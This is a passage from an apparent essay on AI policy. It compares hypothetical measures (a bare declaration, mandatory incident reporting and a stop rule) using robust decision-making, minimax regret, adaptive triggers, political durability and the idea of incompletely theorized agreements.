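3. The analysts search the scenarios for futures in which a promising policy does badly.
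4. They change the policy to deal with those failures, and search again.

The result is a policy that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives in most futures, along with a list of the futures in which it doesn't. Lempert and colleagues tried this on global sustainable development. None of the fixed strategies they tested was robust. The strategy they settled on, "Safety Valve", sets an environmental milestone but lets policymakers relax it if it becomes too expensive.

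That is an escape clause, but a more useful one than "as appropriate", because the policy states in advance which condition opens it.

Lempert and colleagues also judge each policy by the values of all the parties, but their test differs from acceptability because a measure can serve a camp's values even though the camp objects to it. A growth-minded minister might oppose incident reporting and then find that early reports prevented a disaster that would have turned voters against AI. Campaigners might welcome a declaration that uses their preferred language and gain nothing from it.

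### An invented example

Suppose a government is choosing between three measures, and AI has two possible futures. In the slow future, AI improves gradually and causes familiar kinds of harm. In the fast future, developers build dangerous systems within a few years. Each score shows how much better or worse a measure is than doing nothing, which scores 0 in both futures. The scores are hypothetical and only illustrate the reasoning.

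| Measure | Slow future | Fast future | Worst score | Largest regret | Who objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | Camps worried about harm |
| Bare declaration | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 | Nobody |
| Mandatory incident reporting | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | Some developers |
| Stop rule | -3 | 8 | -3 | 4 | The growth camp |

The declaration helps a little in the slow future, perhaps by getting officials to talk to each other, and not at all in the fast one. Reporting helps in both, but more in the fast future, where it gives early warning. The stop rule prevents a catastrophe in the fast future, but in the slow one it holds back useful products because of dangers that never occur.

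Incident reporting scores at least as well as the declaration in both futures and much better in the fast one, so it is never the worse choice, however likely each future is. A government that prefers the declaration therefore needs a reason other than the scores, and the usual one is that nobody objects to the declaration.

Choosing between reporting and the stop rule is harder, and two well-known decision rules give different answers.

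The worst-case choice is the measure whose worst score is highest. The worst scores are 0 for the declaration, 1 for reporting and -3 for the stop rule, so the choice is reporting.

Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage discussed around 1950, means picking the measure with the smallest maximum regret across the possible futures. A measure's regret in a given future is the best score any measure gets in that future, minus the measure's own score.

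- In the slow future the best score is 1, so the stop rule has a regret of 1 - (-3) = 4, while the declaration and reporting have none.
- In the fast future the best score is 8, so the declaration has a regret of 8, reporting has a regret of 8 - 3 = 5, and the stop rule has none.

The largest regrets are therefore 8 for the declaration, 5 for reporting and 4 for the stop rule, so the stop rule ranks first because its largest regret is the smallest. The measure that nobody objects to does not rank first under either decision rule.

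A government that trusted its forecasts could compare average scores instead. If the fast future has probability *p*, reporting scores 1 + 2*p* on average and the stop rule scores -3 + 11*p*, so the stop rule is better when *p* is above 4/9, about 44%. Much of the dispute between the camps is about whether *p* is above or below a threshold like this, and a better decision rule won't settle that.

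### How far to trust the decision rules

Neither decision rule is neutral, and small changes in the example can reverse the results.

The worst-case result depends on scoring "doing nothing" as zero in both futures, but in the fast future doing nothing might mean a catastrophe. Suppose that a fast future without any measures is 10 points worse than a slow one. The scores in the fast future then become -10 for the declaration, -7 for reporting and -2 for the stop rule. The stop rule's worst score is still -3, in the slow future, which is now the best worst score. The regrets stay the same because they compare measures only within the same future. Anyone who calls reporting the safe choice on grounds of caution is therefore making an assumption about how bad the fast future would be.

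Minimax regret has problems of its own, several of which Savage himself described. Lempert and colleagues summarise them:

- It can be too sensitive to unlikely disasters. If everybody agreed that the fast future had only a 1% chance, minimax regret would still favour the stop rule, although its average score would be -2.89, against 1.02 for reporting.
- Participants can manipulate it by misstating what they believe. If the growth camp persuaded the others that the stop rule was worth 6 in the fast future and not 8, the largest regret of reporting would fall to 3 and reporting would win.
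- It can be undemocratic, because the weight of a view doesn't depend on how many people hold it.

Under minimax regret, adding an option that nobody would choose can also change the choice between the others. Suppose somebody proposes repealing all existing AI rules, which would score 4 in the slow future and -10 in the fast one. The proposal's largest regret is 18, so nobody using minimax regret would choose it. But it raises the best score in the slow future to 4, which raises the stop rule's regret there to 7. Reporting, with a largest regret of 5, now replaces the stop rule as the choice.

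Reporting also does better when regret is measured as a share of the best possible score in each future, another measure that Lempert and colleagues suggest. The stop rule's regret of 4 in the slow future is 400% of the best score there, while reporting's regret of 5 in the fast future is 63%.

So neither rule can prove that a government should adopt reporting or a stop rule. Both rules are better at rejecting measures than at choosing between the good ones. Some people would not want a robust measure anyway. Lempert and colleagues point out that an entrepreneur may care more about the few futures with huge gains than about doing reasonably well in most of them, and parts of the growth camp probably feel this way about AI.

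### A stop rule that waits for evidence

Robust strategies are often adaptive, meaning they change in a planned way as new information arrives. In the example, a government could require incident reports now and write a stop rule that applies only if the reports reveal certain signs of danger. Suppose this combination scores 1 in the slow future, as reporting alone does, and 6 in the fast one, because the stop comes a little late. Its largest regret is 2, lower than that of any measure in the table, and its worst score is 1, the same as reporting's.

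It would still have the lowest regret if officials were only moderately good at reading the signs. If they missed the signs in half of the fast futures, its average score there would be 4.5 and its regret 3.5. False alarms could do more damage. If officials stopped development needlessly in a quarter of the slow futures, its average score there would fall from 1 to 0.

People who disagree about the future may also find it easier to agree on a conditional rule. Lempert and colleagues give the example of an environmental assessment before a construction project. Supporters and opponents can both accept the assessment if they believe its findings will decide whether the project goes ahead. By the same logic, people who are sure dangerous AI is decades away should expect a conditional stop rule to burden them very little.

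The growth camp mostly objects anyway. Its members may worry about false alarms, distrust whoever would read the signs, or expect the thresholds to become stricter once the rule exists. Changing "must" to "should" does not reduce false alarms, but drafters can address these worries without weakening the rule's effect in the fast future, for example by requiring two independent findings before a stop, or by having each stop expire after 60 days unless officials renew it.

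Lempert and colleagues warn that decision makers can also feign adaptivity to postpone hard choices or pass them on to somebody else. The Seoul ministers' plan for risk thresholds looked adaptive, but nobody had to act when the target date came. A genuinely adaptive rule states what sign to watch for, who watches for it, and what happens when they find it.

### Why useful measures attract objections

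People often object to the features that make a measure robust. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, explains this with the economics of public goods. If a developer slows down or pays for emergency capacity, many people benefit a little, but the developer bears the whole cost. Vagueness also preserves companies' bargaining power with regulators and competitors, so they resist written triggers, which reduce their freedom to decide later.

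Mengesha argues that existing safety frameworks concentrate on preventing disasters and neglect what happens when prevention fails. He wants a public authority to keep a registry of scenarios, for which developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would file plans in advance. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the filer would do, and what resources it would commit. A company might post a bond and lose it if it failed to act when its own trigger occurred.

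The registry would not require the parties to agree on how likely any scenario is. A company that thinks a self-copying model is science fiction could still file a plan for one, and could probably write it quickly. According to the paper, openness about these plans might substantially improve coordination even without legal commitments. It would be harder to get agreement on the bonds.

Some experiments support fixing the triggers in advance. Mengesha cites games about climate change in which players had to contribute enough money together to avoid a disaster. When they didn't know where the threshold was, cooperation collapsed, even among players who understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate. These were small groups playing for money, but if the result carries over to AI, leaving the threshold vague to win more signatures may make the signatories less likely to act together.

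### Adding the indirect effects

The scores above leave out the declaration's effect on later measures, which may be larger than its direct effects. Experiments on voters and activists suggest that a weak measure can reduce support for a stronger one, although some evidence suggests the opposite.

Suppose the declaration changes the chance that the government later adopts mandatory reporting, which scores 1 in the slow future and 3 in the fast one. A change of 20 percentage points is worth 0.2 in the slow future and 0.6 in the fast one. This assumes that the benefits of the declaration and of reporting can be added together.

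| Effect of the declaration on the chance of reporting | Slow future | Fast future |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| Lowers it by 20 points | 0.8 | -0.6 |
| Raises it by 20 points | 1.2 | 0.6 |

These numbers, too, are illustrations and not estimates, but they show that the declaration is worth having in the slow future even if it makes reporting much less likely. In the fast future it does no direct good, so any reduction in the chance of reporting makes it worse than nothing. The declaration's robustness therefore depends entirely on whether it makes reporting more or less likely, which nobody can measure well.

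Drafters can influence that direction. A declaration is more likely to lead to a reporting duty if it commits its signatories to discuss one at a named meeting than if it describes voluntary measures as the solution.

The camps may also want different indirect effects. If the declaration lowered the chance of a stop rule by 5 points, its score would rise to 1.15 in the slow future and fall to -0.4 in the fast one. Those who expect the slow future would count this as an advantage. Two governments can therefore sign the same text, one hoping it leads to stricter rules and the other hoping it prevents them.

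Mengesha argues that, without strong institutions, we should judge measures by whether they improve on the status quo, not by whether they guarantee safety. That standard is fair, and it underlies residual value, which is what a diluted measure achieves compared with no measure. But the status quo includes the chance that somebody will soon adopt a better measure.

### What agreement is good for

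Agreement has benefits that the scores don't capture. The best-known argument concerns what the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls incompletely theorized agreements, in which people settle what to do and leave open why. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he argues that such agreements are an important source of social stability and a way for people with different beliefs to show each other respect. His Tanner Lectures, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, extend the idea to democratic discussion in general.

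Sunstein observes that when people in a legal dispute disagree about an abstract principle, they move to something more particular. Summit drafters have usually done the opposite, replacing a particular duty that governments disagreed about with an abstraction such as "trustworthy AI". Defending a vague declaration as an incompletely theorized agreement therefore gets the idea almost backwards.

But Sunstein also offers a better defence of abstract texts. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007) describes a second kind of agreement, in which people accept an abstract formula such as "freedom of speech" but disagree about what it means in practice. Sunstein considers such agreements crucial for making constitutions. A country that had waited until everybody agreed on the limits of free speech might still have no constitution.

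But a constitution usually comes with courts to decide what the formula means, and the summit texts have none.

Stix and Maas, who brought Sunstein's idea to AI policy, suggest several areas where people worried about present harms and people worried about future ones could support the same policy, including norms for publishing research that others could misuse, limits on military AI, and protection against disinformation. They also expect such policies to remain useful for longer, since the policies would neither assume that AI will advance further nor become obsolete if it does. Agreement and robustness can therefore go together in this respect.

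They acknowledge three weaknesses. An agreement that leaves the reasons for it open can break down without warning when those reasons lead the parties to different conclusions about a new case. Two governments that both support reporting "serious incidents" may discover only after a breach that one meant deaths and the other meant any loss of control. An early agreement on one policy can also end a discussion that might have led everyone to prefer a better one.

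The third weakness applies most directly to the summit texts. If the parties agree only on something like "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", and not on a policy such as a certification scheme with specified tests, they get what Stix and Maas call a "worst-of-both-worlds scenario", in which they have stopped debating their principles but still have no policy.

In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) propose two broad aims to make a polarised debate more useful. The first is to create conditions in which people keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI. The second is to have enough stability between rival powers to create those conditions. Most camps could probably accept both. Predd and colleagues want the debate to go on to produce concrete strategies, and the objections will start then.

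*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay published in Asterisk in November 2025, shows what agreement on particulars can look like between two groups with opposite forecasts. One group had published a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years, and its members' median dates for AI that matches top humans at virtually everything were 2030, 2033 and 2035. The other group expects AI to spread gradually, like electricity, and thinks people will outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

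Both groups nevertheless support requiring frontier developers to be open about their safety measures, independent audits of models during and after training, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and more technical expertise in government. They see many such actions as "sensible in any possible future world". Their agreement is roughly a human version of the test that Lempert and colleagues run on a computer, since each group has checked the measures against the future it expects.

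The essay is good evidence that these measures are robust, but weaker evidence that they are acceptable. Its authors are researchers who already take AI policy seriously, and none of them was speaking for a government or a company that would have to obey the rules. When US senators proposed compulsory access to new models in 2026, one objection blocked the bill. The evidence of robustness is also limited, because the authors agree that AI systems will often be misaligned in ways that evaluations don't detect, and they expect the auditors they recommend to miss things.

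Legitimacy is also a reason to consult widely, even when consultation doesn't improve the rule. People have more reason to obey a rule they had a say in, and most of the countries that frontier AI will affect don't build it. If five rich governments designed an excellent stop rule among themselves, other governments could still fairly ask who had authorised them. Legitimacy doesn't require everybody to have a veto, though, since parliaments pass legitimate laws by majority vote.

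### Lasting and working

Agreement also helps a measure survive elections. If only one party supports a law, the next government may repeal it. Stix and Maas warned in 2021 that political moods might shift and make progress on AI policy much harder, and argued that gains made early could last. The mood did shift between the Seoul and Paris summits, but only some of the earlier gains lasted.

Political durability is the likelihood that a measure will stay in force as governments change. It is different from effectiveness, and a measure's score is the product of the two. Suppose that mandatory reporting has a 90% chance of still being in force when it is needed, and the stop rule has a 30% chance because the growth camp will try to repeal it. Reporting then scores 0.9 in the slow future and 2.7 in the fast one, and the stop rule scores -0.9 and 2.4. Reporting is now better in both futures,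 so minimax regret no longer favors the stop rule.

This is probably the best practical argument for choosing a measure that more people accept. It is weaker if a measure's chance of survival depends on which future occurs, as it probably does. A government would find it hard to repeal a stop rule just after a frightening incident, so 30% may be too low an estimate of the rule's chance of survival in the fast future, where the rule matters most.

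The declaration gets little credit in the same calculation, because its score in the fast future is 0 even if it is certain to survive. Governments have no reason to repeal a text that requires nothing of them, so its survival is not evidence that it is useful.

How long a measure lasts also depends less on how many parties sign it than on whether the people who could end it want to keep it. Some of those people will take office only after the signing. Measures also last when they gain defenders, as the British and American safety institutes did but the Seoul plan for risk thresholds did not. Companies that have paid to comply with a rule may defend it too, if repealing it would help rivals that haven't.

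A measure can be both effective and durable. Stix and Maas describe how American scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s remained in close agreement on concrete policy goals, persuaded officials and built links with Soviet colleagues. Their work helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which lasted until the United States withdrew thirty years later. The scientists agreed on a specific restriction, and only two governments had to accept it.

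A weak measure that lasts can also do harm if people treat it as the final answer. A review date helps because the signatories then have to decide by a certain day whether to strengthen, keep or end the measure, so its survival at least reflects a decision.

### Questions to ask about a weak measure

Four questions help to separate a measure with residual value from one that only gives the appearance of action.

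A simple way to check whether a promise requires anyone to act differently is to describe an action that would break it. Developing a model past a published threshold would break the Seoul commitments, at least until the company changed the threshold. It is hard to think of a government action that would break the New Delhi Declaration. A promise to do what the signatories already do also doesn't change their behavior, unless there is a real chance that they would otherwise have stopped.

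Somebody other than the party that made the promise should check whether it was kept, and they need access to the evidence and a standard to compare it with. If nobody has that job, journalists and researchers can sometimes do it, but only if the measure makes some information public.

A breach could lead to a fine, an order, exclusion from something valuable, or only bad publicity. Somebody also has to decide that a breach has happened. A large penalty that nobody has the authority to impose is weaker than a small one imposed every time.

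*Does the text leave behind a body, a date or a public record that people can use?* If so, it can be worth having even if it fails on the other three questions. The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer is an example.

The answers should come from the measure's wording, not the press release, and it helps to ask the questions of someone who wanted the measure to include more.

Six edits reduced the stop rule in the opening section to a statement that a developer "should aim to pause" a release "where appropriate", which fails on all four questions. The drafters could add one sentence: "Within 30 days of a model crossing the threshold, the developer must publish whether it paused, and why." The developer still wouldn't have to pause, so the growth camp would have little new to object to. But the developer would have to publish its decision and reasons by a deadline, anyone could check whether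 it had, and a legislator who wants a real stop rule would have a record of when companies chose not to pause.
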